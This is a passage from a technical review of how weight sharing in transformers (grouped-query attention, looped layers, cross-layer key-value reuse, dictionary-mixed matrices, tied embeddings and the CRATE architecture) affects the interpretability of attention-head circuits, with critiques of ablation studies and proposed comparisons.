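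### Other weak points in the comparison

Venkatesh concedes that the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that only matched models could isolate the effect of GQA. Their layers also differ, because Pythia's attention heads and MLP read the same input, whereas Qwen2.5's MLP reads the residual stream after the heads have written to it. Damage to the heads in layer 0 of Qwen2.5 therefore directly changes the input to that layer's MLP.

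Venkatesh's induction scores are attention weights, which measure how strongly each head attends to the token it should copy. If heads were also removed in order of these scores, the Pythia counts may be too high, because a head can attend to the right token without affecting the prediction. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that a test based only on the attention pattern was worse at identifying the training examples that build induction heads than one that included what the head writes. Xu found that some previous-token heads in a partly trained model had sharp attention patterns, but removing these heads did no specific harm.

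The choice of performance measure could also matter, since Venkatesh used a different one for each task, logits for object identification and loss for induction. When Xu removed nine early heads from Pythia 1B, the logit of the correct next token fell by 3.0, but the loss rose by only 0.05. The same circuit could therefore look fragile when measured by logits and robust when measured by loss.

The text and the tables also disagree. On factual recall, the table gives one removal for Qwen2.5-0.5B, while the text gives one for all three Qwen2.5 models in one place and eight for the 0.5B model in another. This affects one of the paper's main claims, that factual recall undergoes a "phase transition" between 0.5B and 1.5B and collapses into a single bottleneck. If the right number is eight, GQA alone doesn't produce a one-head circuit. If it is one, the circuit was already that concentrated in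 the smallest model and only moved from layer 4 to layer 0. The text also attributes a 97.2% loss of accuracy in the 1.5B model to removing one KV head, but the table's caption attributes it to removing all of layer 0.

### Whether the circuits are stable

As evidence of stability, Venkatesh reports that Qwen2.5's most important heads were the same on both sets of facts, while Pythia's changed. In Pythia-6.9B, for example, the most important head was in layer 4 for one set and layer 16 for the other. This kind of stability would help anyone who wanted to monitor a model by watching a few heads.

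But the two sets of facts were much more alike for Qwen2.5:

| Model | Facts it knew | Facts its whole family knew | Overlap | Removals on each set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 91 | 84 | 92% | 135 and 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 265 | 84 | 32% | 36 and 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 357 | 84 | 24% | 4 and 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 267 | 230 | 86% | 1 and 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 299 | 230 | 77% | 1 and 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 330 | 230 | 70% | 1 and 1 |

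The count changed only in the two models with little overlap. Pythia-160M, an MHA model with a high overlap, had the same count both times. If removing a KV head breaks the model altogether, that head will rank at the top for any set of facts, so its stable ranking is not useful for monitoring.

### Head studies in other models with shared keys and values

Researchers have not found the very small induction circuits in other GQA models that one would expect if GQA concentrates circuits. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) removed between one and ten induction heads from several models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which uses GQA. Removing one head had little effect on how well the models continued patterns, but removing more heads easily broke the Llama model. In Gemma-2-2B, another GQA model, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average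 Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found the strongest induction head in layer 15 and others in layers 4, 17 and 22. This was a survey of attention patterns, not an ablation, but it does not suggest a single bottleneck.

MHA models seem to spread induction widely, as Venkatesh says. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* removed the five strongest induction heads from each of its models, which included GPT-2 and Pythia, and the models lost between 3.6% and 63.7% of their benefit from repetition. Evidence that GQA models differ is missing.

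One study of latent attention does report concentration. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a 114-million-parameter model with 24 layers and found all of its induction heads in layer 12, though induction was still spread across five heads. They suggest that the shared compressed vector forces induction heads into the same layer, but they trained no MHA model for comparison. The heads also put only 19% to 25% of their attention on the right token, measured on short children's stories, so a different threshold or text might have given a different list of heads.

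### Components that serve every task

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether a circuit is specific to its task. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, object identification and science questions, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, all of which share KV heads. They treated each query head and each MLP as one component and kept the top 10% of components for each example. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its examples.

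These circuits were consistent across examples. With the main extraction method, a task's circuit typically covered 89% of the components found for a single example. But the circuits weren't specific to their tasks, since removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a second extraction method, this gap was 5.4 points. For circuits made of individual MLP neurons, it was 27 to 29 points, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

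In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLPs and three attention heads belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. One head was an attention sink, which sent 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt. The other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for the task. Removing the components that belonged only to the object-identification circuit had little effect on object identification.

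The layer-0 KV heads in Qwen2.5 look much like this, in that they are consistent, necessary and not specific to any task. Every ablation study will find such a component, but it may be hard to explain because a full description has to cover its part in every task. A model with such components scores better when the measure is how many heads must be ablated to cause 80% damage. However, Li and Subramani didn't run the comparison on MHA models, so their results don't show that sharing KV heads makes circuits less specific.

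### The nearest thing to a matched series

Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Periodic Weak Spots*, trained small models that differ only in how they store keys and values, including ordinary models with 16 query heads and one, four or eight KV heads per layer. They tested retrieval by hiding 64 key-value pairs in a text and asking for one of them. To remove a KV head, they replaced the outputs of its query heads, at the last position only, with their averages over other prompts, which avoids the main problem with zeroing.

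Ablations have also tested a different kind of sharing, which compresses several neighbouring tokens into one cache entry, as in DeepSeek-V4. In an uncompressed model with one KV head per layer, removing an important layer's KV head hurt retrieval about equally wherever the hidden item was. In a model that compressed eight tokens into one entry, some heads mattered only for items at certain positions within the block, and different heads covered different positions. Anyone analysing the compressed model has to explain this division of labour, which the uncompressed model lacks. In this case, sharing appears to have moved complexity from the cache into the heads that read it.

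The series doesn't settle Venkatesh's question because it has no model with 16 KV heads (true MHA), and the researchers didn't count how many heads retrieval needs as the number of KV heads grows. Removing one KV head also has a different effect in each model. It affects 2 of the 16 query heads when there are eight KV heads, 4 when there are four, and all 16 when there is only one. Counting KV heads would therefore make retrieval look most concentrated in the models with the most sharing, whatever they had learned.

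### A comparison that would isolate the effect

A few simple experiments would remove some of the doubt about Qwen2.5. One could zero the 12 query heads in layer 0 of the 1.5B model one at a time, remove the other KV head, and replace outputs with their averages instead of zeros, measuring the loss on ordinary text each time.

To find out whether GQA itself concentrates circuits, one could convert an MHA model to GQA and compare its circuits before and after. The standard conversion, as Khan, Khaquan and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Beyond Uniform Query Distribution*, puts query heads into groups and averages the key and value heads of each group. The model then needs further training to recover. The comparison could run as follows:

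1. Make two copies of an MHA model. Convert one to GQA and leave the other alone.
2. Train both on the same further data. The unconverted copy needs this too, because extra training can change circuits by itself.
3. Continue until both predict text about equally well.
4. Remove query heads one at a time in both copies, in the order of their measured effect, and count how many each task needs.
5. Remove whole groups. In the GQA copy, this means one KV head. In the MHA copy, it means the same query heads, silenced together.
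6. Repeat the removals with other heads from the same layer as controls, and measure the damage to unrelated tasks and ordinary text.

The fifth step is the one that Venkatesh's comparison lacks. It gives every KV head an exact counterpart in a model without sharing.

| Result in the GQA copy | Meaning |
|---|---|
| As many query heads per task as in the MHA copy | sharing only made the removable unit bigger |
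| Fewer query heads per task, and no more damage to other tasks | circuits became more concentrated |
| Removing a group damages more unrelated tasks than in the MHA copy | complexity moved into the shared keys and values |

Equal performance would again be difficult to achieve. *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them* (2024) converted Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B to eight KV heads per layer. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, the original MHA model scored 68.3%, and the model converted without first aligning its heads scored 58.2%. Transforming the heads to resemble each other before merging them raised the converted model's score to 63.6%, which is still too far below the original for a fair comparison of circuits.

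A converted model also inherits circuits that formed without sharing, and a model trained with GQA from the start might form different ones. Testing this requires a series of models trained from scratch, such as Zhu and colleagues' series with a 16-KV-head model added. Larger series are feasible, since *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models with many combinations of query and KV heads. It found that adding query heads lowered the loss more than adding the same number of KV heads. Designers who follow that result will build models with larger groups, in which removing one KV head disables more query heads.

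## Sharing across layers and between input and output embeddings

In an ordinary model, a head's depth is a clue to its function. For example, the previous-token head of an induction circuit has to be in an earlier layer than the induction head. Depth is a weaker clue when a model uses the same weights, or the same cached keys and values, at several depths.

### The cost of repeating the same layers

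The 2018 Universal Transformer ran one block of layers repeatedly instead of stacking different ones, and ALBERT later applied the idea to BERT. The ALBERT paper also tested sharing only some of the weights. With word embeddings of 128 numbers, sharing only the attention weights across all 12 layers left the average score on language-understanding tests practically unchanged. Sharing only the MLPs lowered the score by about one and a half points, and sharing both lowered it hardly any further. On those tests, the model seemed to benefit from having separate MLPs in each layer but not from having separate attention weights.

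Text generators lose some performance when layers share attention weights. Zhussip, Shopkhoev and colleagues (2025), in *Share Your Attention*, trained models of 110 to 729 million parameters in which three layers shared each attention matrix. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 4% to 7%, depending on the model's size and which layers shared matrices. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks barely changed in the smallest model but fell by 1.6 points in the largest.

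*Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of distinct blocks while keeping computation fixed. Each block contained one attention layer and one MLP, and every model ran 12 blocks in total.

| Distinct blocks | Times each one runs | Weights | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.5M | 68.1% |
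| 2 | 6 | 4.3M | 72.9% |
| 3 | 4 | 6.1M | 75.4% |
| 4 | 3 | 7.9M | 76.4% |
| 6 | 2 | 11.4M | 78.1% |
| 12 | 1 | 22.0M | 78.2% |

The residual stream in these models is only 384 numbers wide. At a width of 768, one repeated block scored 77.9% and twelve separate blocks scored 78.9%. At a width of 1,024 with 24 steps, the gap was 0.3 points. Running the 384-wide block 18 times instead of 12, or giving it more heads, hardly helped. A repeated block may need a wide stream because the stream has to carry information about which step the computation has reached, whereas a separate layer always runs at the same step. But widening the stream also enlarges the block's matrices, so the experiment doesn't show that this is the reason.

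Several groups have recently released looped language models with one to a few billion parameters. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) divides them into two kinds. In a carry loop, such as Ouro, the prompt enters once and each pass works on the result of the previous one. In a re-read loop, such as Huginn, the stream starts as random noise and the model adds the prompt again on every pass. Ouro runs all of its 24 or 48 layers four times. Huginn loops only its four middle layers, which ran 32 times on average during training, and has two more layers at each end.

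### How a fixed head can change its behaviour

In a looped model, a head has the same QK product on every pass $t$:

$$s_{ij}^{(t)} = \frac{(x_i^{(t)})^\top W_{QK}\, x_j^{(t)}}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

It can attend somewhere new only if the stream has changed. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, turn this into a bound. If $X_t$ holds the stream vectors entering a given layer on pass $t$, and $A_t$ is the attention pattern there, then

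$$\lVert A_t - A_{t-1}\rVert \le c\,\lVert W_{QK}\rVert\,\lVert X_t - X_{t-1}\rVert ,$$

where $c$ depends on the head width and the size of the inputs. Once the stream stops changing, so does the attention.

Blayney and colleagues ran four looped language models on school mathematics problems. In Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama model, each layer's stream quickly settled to a fixed value. The values differed between layers, so the stream went through the same cycle on every pass. Ouro never settled, but each layer's attention pattern stayed similar from pass to pass within the trained number of passes. In Ouro and Parcae, a single pass also went through much the same stages as a whole ordinary model, judging by how widely attention was spread at each depth. An analyst could therefore describe each layer once and expect the description to hold on later passes, though for Ouro only up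 to the trained number, because its layers drift after that.

Olszowiec and colleagues measured how much individual attention heads change between passes in eight looped language models. They described each head in the last looped layer by eight statistics about where it attended, then divided the change in those statistics between passes by the typical distance between two heads. A ratio of 0 means that the head never changes, and a ratio of 1 means that it changes as much as two heads typically differ. The ratios ranged from 0.02 to 0.44, and about half of the change was common to all heads. They conclude that heads keep their roles across passes.

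This evidence covers one layer and shows where its heads attend, not what they copy. The researchers also gave the models prompts that stated the answer before asking the question. In the same layer of Ouro's 1.4-billion-parameter version, attention from the end of the prompt to the stated answer rose 16-fold within two passes. A head can keep the same general attention pattern yet attend to something quite different, because earlier passes have given it new content to match.

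In the image model of Byra and colleagues, the shared weights have different effects at different steps. The head that was best at locating the object was most accurate around the middle of the computation, then became worse while the model's classification improved. The researchers also split each weight matrix into independent directions and removed the least important ones without retraining. When they removed 60% of the value matrix's directions, accuracy was about 54% if they chose the directions separately for each step, but only 23% if they removed the same ones at every step. Many of the directions they kept were important at most steps, so the block seems to have a common core of directions plus others that matter only at certain steps.

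The image model may reuse its heads more than Ouro does because it has only one block, whereas Ouro can divide the work among at least 24 layers on each pass.

### What moves into the stream

Some looped models receive an explicit signal of which pass they are on, a learned vector $\tau_t$ added to every position before pass $t$. In the first layer of the block, leaving out normalisation and RoPE, this changes the score to

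$$(x_i + \tau_t)^\top W_{QK}(x_j + \tau_t) = x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j + \tau_t^\top W_{QK}\,x_j + \text{terms that are the same for every } j .$$

The last terms cancel in the softmax. On pass $t$, the middle term raises the attention scores of keys with certain content, regardless of the query. A head with fixed weights can therefore follow a different rule on each pass because $\tau_t$ changes.

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, found a model that learned such a signal on its own. They trained small looped transformers, with three layers of two heads each, to follow chains of relations, such as finding the city of Anna's mother's employer. In one design, the position where the model gives its answer holds the current entity. On each pass, that position attends to the next relation in the chain and updates the entity.

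Since the heads' weights are the same on every pass, something in the stream has to indicate which relation comes next. Liang and colleagues compared each relation's vector just before the model used it with its vector two passes later. The average difference gave a direction separating unused relations from used ones. When they replaced a relation's vector with the later one, the model skipped that relation, and accuracy on that step fell to 9.4%. Adding the direction back raised accuracy to 93.8%, the same as without any intervention, while a random direction of equal length had no effect. They ran these tests on a longer chain than any in training, at a position they had not used to estimate the direction.

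These heads do have one describable role, attending to the next unused relation. In an untied model, separate layers could each handle a fixed place in the chain, so the order of the layers would determine which relation comes next. The looped model instead records its place in the residual stream. Some complexity has therefore moved from the weights to the activations, but here a few directions are enough to describe it.

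However, the layout of the weights doesn't determine where a model keeps the count. Liang and colleagues trained a second looped design on the same task, and it stores each intermediate entity at the position of its relation, moving along the text as it goes. The two designs also differ in how they supply the prompt and choose the number of passes, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible.

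### Decoding the intermediate steps

Every pass of a looped model ends at the same place in the network, so an analyst can stop after any pass and use the model's output layers to see what it would predict. In an ordinary model, this method, called the logit lens, applies the output matrix to vectors from earlier layers, which the matrix never received in training.

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) uses this method and others to compare looped and untied models. In the task, the prompt lists the links of a ring of 16 nodes in random order, and the model has to report the node a given number of hops from a starting point. One model ran a block of four layers eight times, and the other had 32 separate layers. The table shows how many of five runs learned the task.

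| Peak learning rate | Looped, 3.2M weights | Untied, 25.7M weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.0003 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

At the middle rate, both designs usually solve the task, so we can compare how they do it. Sesodia and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover each intermediate node from the stream. In the looped model, successive nodes became readable gradually over the passes. In the untied model, almost nothing beyond the starting node was readable before layer 25, and then all the nodes became readable within a few layers.

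The looped model also uses these states. The researchers replaced its stream vectors partway through with vectors from a prompt that had the same ring but a different starting node. The model then completed the other prompt's walk. In two of three runs, it did so every time the replacement came after the second pass or a later one.

This is some of the best evidence that sharing weights can make a computation easier to follow. However, one looped run reached the right answer even though most of the intermediate nodes never became readable, and models with only four passes fitted several hops into a single pass. The untied model also developed readable steps when the researchers trained some of its intermediate layers to predict the next token, so readability depends partly on training, not only on weight sharing. The task also makes the steps easier to read, because each one has a single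 correct answer.

Natural language has been harder. Sesodia and colleagues cite earlier work that found little sign of a step-by-step chain in Huginn. They suggest that linear probes might reveal more than the output layers used in that work, and that Huginn's varying number of passes may have prevented a fixed schedule from forming. Olszowiec and colleagues found that in six of their eight models, 76% to 89% of answer tokens already had their final prediction after the first pass. For those tokens, decoding later passes mostly shows the model becoming more certain. In the other two models, only 33% had settled after the first pass. LoopUS, a looped version of an ordinary Qwen3 model, reached 96% after the second pass, but Huginn took eight to eleven passes to reach 90%.

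### Later layers that reuse earlier keys and values

A model can also keep separate queries, output matrices and MLPs in every layer but let later layers use keys and values from earlier ones. If layer $\ell$ reuses the cache of layer $m$, its scores and output become

$$s_{ij} \propto (x_i^{(\ell)})^\top (W_Q^{(\ell)})^\top W_K^{(m)}\, x_j^{(m)}, \qquad \text{output} = W_O^{(\ell)} W_V^{(m)} \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j^{(m)} .$$

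The head compares the current token's stream at layer $\ell$ with every other token's stream at layer $m$, and it also copies from layer $m$. To explain what the head matches on, an analyst has to look at the features present at layer $m$, even if those features have changed by layer $\ell$.

Google's smallest Gemma 4 models share keys and values across layers, while the larger ones reuse keys as values within a layer. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, only the first 15 of E2B's 35 layers compute keys and values. Each of the other 20 reuses those from the last of those 15 with the same attention type, local or global. In E4B, 24 of 42 layers compute their own. At a context of 128,000 tokens, this saves about 2.7 gigabytes of memory in E2B and 6 in E4B. Raschka notes that reuse reduces what the model can represent, though the original paper on cross-layer attention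 reported that small models could lose very little.

Reusing keys and values rules out many paths through E2B. Layer 14, counting from zero, is the last to compute keys and values, so nothing that layers 14 to 34 write at one token can reach another token, except by changing the text the model generates. The previous-token head of an induction circuit must therefore be in layers 0 to 13, because its output has to be in the residual stream before layer 14 computes its keys. The induction head can be in a much later layer.

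An ordinary 35-layer model has 595 pairs of layers in which the earlier layer could affect the later one through the later layer's keys or values, compared with 369 in E2B. Within E2B's top 20 layers, an earlier head can still affect a later one, but only through the later head's queries at the same token.

Reuse makes other experiments less specific. E2B's five global layers from layer 14 onwards all read one cache, so editing layer 14's key matrix changes attention in all five. The layers also use the cache differently. *Who Should Score the Cache?* (2026), a study of which tokens a model should keep when it has to shrink its cache, found that E2B's four later layers put 2.4 times as much question-driven attention on the answer as layer 14 did. When only 10% of the tokens could be kept, choosing them by a consensus ranking gave results 22 percentage points better than choosing the ones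 layer 14 attended to most. In E4B, where the layer that writes the cache is deeper in the network, the gain was only 6 points and could have been due to chance. An analyst who looked only at the layer that produces a key could badly misjudge what E2B uses it for.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 40 layers. All but the first two attend to both a local window of recent tokens and a compressed version of the whole text. Each of these 38 layers uses one of three modes for attending to the compressed text.

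| Mode | Keys and values | Choice of entries to attend to |
|---|---|---|
| Full | computed in this layer | made in this layer |
| Reindex | from an earlier layer | made in this layer |
| Reuse | from an earlier layer | from an earlier layer |

Every layer still has its own queries and its own keys and values for the local window. In Reuse mode, however, an entry may get no attention, whatever the current head's query, because an earlier layer didn't select it. Similarly, Reindex layers in the top half of the network can choose only from candidates that an earlier layer has narrowed down, so an analyst has to examine that layer's selection as well as the head.

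The top half also computes its long-range keys and values from the stream at layer 20. As in Gemma, this limits which paths can carry information between distant tokens. Unlike in Gemma, later layers can still pass new results along through the local windows, a short distance at a time. Together with storing each number in four bits, these changes shrink the long-range cache to about a quarter the size of the one in the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The new model also performs better, but it is much larger and has other changes, so we can't tell from this comparison how much reuse hurts performance.

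### Layers mixed from a common dictionary

Zhussip and colleagues propose a less rigid way of sharing than giving several layers identical matrices. In their method, MASA, each layer mixes its matrices from a common set, or dictionary. For the keys, for example,

$$W_K^{(\ell)} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} c_{\ell s}\, D_s ,$$

where all layers use the same matrices $D_s$ and each layer learns its own mixing weights $c_{\ell s}$. Queries, values and outputs have dictionaries of their own. In the main experiments, $S$ is a third of the number of layers, so using dictionaries for all four types removes two thirds of the attention weights. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

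| Attention matrices | Attention weights removed | 110M | 335M | 729M | Average accuracy, 729M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate in every layer | none | 76.1 | 44.5 | 30.9 | 42.1% |
| Same in neighbouring layers | 67% | 80.4 | 47.4 | 32.4 | 40.5% |
| Dictionaries for Q, K and V | 50% | 72.1 | 42.3 | 30.8 | 41.7% |
| Dictionaries for Q, K, V and O | 67% | 72.8 | 45.0 | 31.3 | 41.3% |

Mixing clearly works better than plain sharing, but its advantage over the ordinary model disappears as the models grow. The smaller models were also trained on very little text. When Zhussip and colleagues trained the 110M model on 30 times as much text, dictionaries for Q, K and V gave lower perplexity than the ordinary model on Wikipedia text (41.1 against 42.4), but higher perplexity on stories and slightly lower accuracy.

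They also tested whether different types of matrix could share one dictionary. Each row below is for the 110M model with 16 dictionary matrices in total.

| Dictionaries | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Q, K, V and O separate | 72.8 | 33.74% |
| Q and V together | 73.6 | 33.95% |
| K and V together | 75.0 | 33.87% |
| Q and K together | 78.1 | 33.09% |
| Q, K and V together | 85.0 | 32.86% |

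Zhussip and colleagues conclude that separate dictionaries are best. Their table overstates the case because its row for separate dictionaries repeats the results of the model that leaves the output matrices unshared. When the right model is used for the comparison, separate dictionaries have better perplexity but not better accuracy. Queries and keys are the worst pair to combine, which agrees with Kayyam and colleagues' language models, where Q=K does worse than K=V.

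The dictionary has a gauge freedom of its own. Replacing the $S$ matrices with any $S$ linearly independent mixtures of them, and adjusting the mixing weights to match, leaves every layer unchanged. With four matrices, this freedom has 16 parameters for each type. Zhussip and colleagues deliberately put no constraint on the dictionary that would favour one version over another. A single dictionary matrix therefore has no fixed meaning as a basic operation that layers combine, and the mixing weights they plot for each layer have no fixed meaning either.

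The circuits don't become fewer either. Substituting the mixtures into a head's QK product gives

$$W_{QK}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{r=1}^{S} c^Q_{\ell s}\, c^K_{\ell r}\, (D^Q_s)^\top D^K_r .$$

In the 12-layer model, where $S = 4$, each head position has 16 such products, from which the layers build 12 QK circuits. In the 24-layer models, where $S = 8$, each has 64 products for 24 circuits. An analyst would therefore do better to multiply out each layer's matrices and study them in the usual way, so having fewer weights hardly reduces the work.

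The dictionary makes layers easier to compare. A change of basis inside a head has to apply to the whole dictionary, so the third head's keys normally use the same coordinates in layer 2 as in layer 10.

Zhussip and colleagues also compressed already trained Llama models, grouping neighbouring layers according to how little they changed the model's predictions. In Llama 3.2 1B, the first and last layers always ended up in groups of their own, while most of the middle layers could share. Looped models such as Huginn are similarly designed with separate layers at both ends.

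### Tied input and output embeddings

Using one matrix for both embeddings changes how to interpret the tables that Elhage and colleagues compute from a head's weights. With an embedding $W_E$ and an unembedding $W_U$, the tables for a head in a one-layer model are

$$\text{QK table} = W_E^\top W_{QK}\, W_E, \qquad \text{OV table} = W_U\, W_{OV}\, W_E .$$

The QK table uses input embeddings on both sides, while the OV table uses input embeddings on one side and output embeddings on the other. Tying sets $W_U = W_E^\top$, so the OV table becomes $W_E^\top W_{OV} W_E$, and both tables use the same vectors on both sides.

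In an untied model, a head that copies "Potter" has to turn the vector for reading "Potter" into the one for predicting it. In a tied model they are the same vector, so a head can copy by passing it along unchanged. Large diagonal entries in the OV table still mean that the head raises the probability of the tokens it attends to. But in a tied model they are weaker evidence that training built the head for copying, because a head that only moves word vectors around for later layers to use would have them too.

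The path that skips all the layers has a similar problem. Its table is $W_U W_E$, which in an untied model can store simple facts about word pairs, such as that "Potter" often follows "Harry". Tying turns this table into $W_E^\top W_E$, which is symmetric and has no negative entries on its diagonal, like the scores of a head with Q=K. If "Harry" raises the logit of "Potter", then "Potter" raises the logit of "Harry" by the same amount. "Harry" also raises its own logit, although words rarely repeat immediately. Attention heads or MLPs have to correct both errors, so some of the structure an analyst finds in them may exist only because of tying.

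A tied matrix probably fits its output role better than its input role. At every position, the softmax over the vocabulary produces a gradient for all the word vectors, whereas the input role produces one only for words in the text. Most of the output gradients are tiny, though, so their number alone doesn't show that the output role has more influence. One could test this by training two models that differ only in whether the matrices are tied, then checking whether the distances between word vectors in the tied model are closer to those in the untied model's unembedding or its embedding. If they are closer to the unembedding, a QK table computed from tied vectors would partly reflect which words are likely to appear in the same contexts, even if the head uses information added later to tell those words apart.

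## Architectures that tie weights in order to be interpretable

Most of the designs so far share weights to save memory or parameters, and any gain in clarity is a by-product. In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) instead chose a mathematical goal for the vectors in the residual stream and worked out what a layer should do to approach it. In the resulting model, CRATE (Coding RAte reduction TransformEr), the attention heads each use a single matrix for queries, keys and values. They call the model a white box, meaning that every layer has a known purpose before training begins. Showing that it also has few weights, small circuits or heads that a person can describe would take separate evidence.

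### Attention as a compression step

CRATE's goal is for the token vectors to lie close to a set of low-dimensional subspaces, to have few nonzero entries, and still to spread out enough that different inputs stay distinct. Attention handles the first part. Each head $h$ has a subspace, spanned by the columns of a matrix $U_h$, which are perpendicular and of length 1. With the $n$ token vectors as the columns of $X$, the coding rate estimates how much storage the tokens' projections onto these subspaces need at precision $\varepsilon$:

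$$R^c(X) = \tfrac12\sum_h \log\det\big(I + \beta G_h\big), \qquad G_h = X^\top U_h U_h^\top X, \qquad \beta = \frac{d_h}{n\varepsilon^2}.$$

$G_h$ holds the dot products between projected tokens, so it is the same kind of Gram matrix that a Q=K head uses for its scores. The rate is low when the projections are short or point in only a few directions. The derivation goes as follows:

1. The gradient of the rate is $\beta\sum_h U_hU_h^\top X\,(I+\beta G_h)^{-1}$. To lower the rate, a layer subtracts a small multiple $\kappa$ of it.
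2. Inverting a matrix for every head is slow, so Yu and colleagues replace $(I+\beta G_h)^{-1}$ by $I-\beta G_h$. This is accurate only when $\beta G_h$ is small.
3. The step now adds $\kappa\beta^2\sum_h U_hU_h^\top X\,G_h$, in which each token receives the projections of all tokens, weighted by its dot products with them. To let only similar tokens influence each other, they put a softmax around $G_h$.
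4. They simplify the remaining term to a multiple of $X$. This would be exact if the subspaces were perpendicular to each other and together filled the whole space.

For a single position, the result is

$$x_i \leftarrow (1-\kappa\beta)\,x_i + \kappa\beta^2\sum_h U_h\sum_j A^h_{ij}\,U_h^\top x_j ,$$

where $A^h_{ij}$ is the softmax of the scores $x_i^\top U_hU_h^\top x_j$. In an ordinary head, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ would stand where $U_h^\top$ does, and $W_O$ would stand where $U_h$ does. The theory therefore ties the output matrix too, apart from a constant factor. The QK circuit and the OV circuit are the same matrix, $U_hU_h^\top$, and the example head from earlier sections would have 65,536 weights instead of 262,144.

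Such a head compares tokens within one subspace and moves each token towards the average of those it resembles. This description of attention is simple, but it covers only the type of operation. An analyst can't tell from the derivation whether a given subspace represents animal legs or rhyming vowels. The head is also poorly suited to induction, because it copies the same content it matched on.

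### The output matrix in the code

The software does not keep the full tie. In a longer paper with the same title, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) explain that they gave the output its own learned matrix because this made training much faster. Restoring the tie in an image classifier lowered its accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 70.8% to 63.3%.

With a free output matrix, the OV circuit becomes $W_OU_h^\top$, and the head can write its result in any direction. It may still pull similar tokens together, but the architecture no longer guarantees this, and the head could also push them apart or write something unrelated. The published code also doesn't force the shared matrix to have perpendicular rows of length 1. After training, however, the subspaces of different heads were roughly perpendicular, more so in later layers.

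The derivation also differs from the model in how it treats $x_i$. The derived step shrinks $x_i$ by a factor of $1-\kappa\beta$ before adding the attention output, but the model adds the output to an unshrunk (though normalised) $x_i$. With one head and a one-token input, all the attention goes to that token, so the fully tied layer computes $x + \beta UU^\top x$. This makes the projection longer and raises the coding rate, which the layer is meant to reduce.

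A learned output matrix can correct this by pointing the other way, but then the compression comes from training, not the tie. Yu and colleagues' measurements fit this reading. The coding rate usually fell from layer to layer in trained models, but the layers of an untrained model with the same tied matrices did not lower it effectively.

### Sparse coding in place of the MLP

CRATE also replaces the MLP. Each layer has a dictionary $D$, a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix in the example model, whose columns are patterns. The aim is to write each token's vector as a sum of a few patterns with positive weights. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) finds such weights through many small corrections, and a CRATE layer makes one of them:

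$$x_i \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_i + \eta D^\top(x_i - Dx_i) - \eta\lambda\big).$$

The term in the inner brackets is the error left when the entries of $x_i$ themselves serve as pattern weights. Multiplying this error by $D^\top$ turns it into a correction. The layer then subtracts $\eta\lambda$ (0.01 at the default settings) from every entry, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero.

This step also shares weights, because $D$ appears twice. An ordinary MLP has two separate matrices, each four times as large as $D$, so it has eight times as many weights.

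The ReLU step may help interpretability more than the tied attention does. Because ReLU acts on the residual stream itself, the stream's coordinates can't be mixed without changing the model. Each coordinate represents how strongly a pattern is present, whereas the coordinates of an ordinary residual stream have no such built-in meaning.

### Accuracy against ordinary vision transformers

Yu and colleagues compared CRATE with the vision transformer (ViT), an ordinary transformer that treats image patches as tokens. Both were trained on ImageNet.

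| Model | Weights | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1M | 66.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7M | 71.5% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8M | 70.8% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1M | 72.4% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6M | 71.3% |

At about 22 million weights, CRATE is 1.6 points behind the ViT, but more than tripling CRATE's size adds only half a point. With more training data and smaller patches, the Base models were 6.3 points apart (79.5% for CRATE and 85.8% for the ViT), though the ViT had over two and a half times as many weights.

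### Segmentation in the attention maps

The best-known evidence for CRATE's interpretability is that its attention maps outline objects. In *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023) trained models only to name what an image contains. They then turned the attention from the class token, an extra token that collects information for the final answer, into masks. They scored these masks by mIoU, their average overlap with human-drawn masks, where 100 is perfect.

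| Model | Training | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Small | image labels | 23.9 |
| CRATE-Base | image labels | 23.6 |
| ViT-Small | image labels | 14.1 |
| ViT-Base | image labels | 19.2 |
| ViT-Small | DINO | 27.0 |
| ViT-Base | DINO | 27.3 |

DINO, a method of training without labels, was already known to produce such maps in ordinary ViTs. CRATE's maps approach DINO's in quality with ordinary training, but its advantage over the ViT trained with labels shrinks from 9.8 points to 4.4 at the larger model size.

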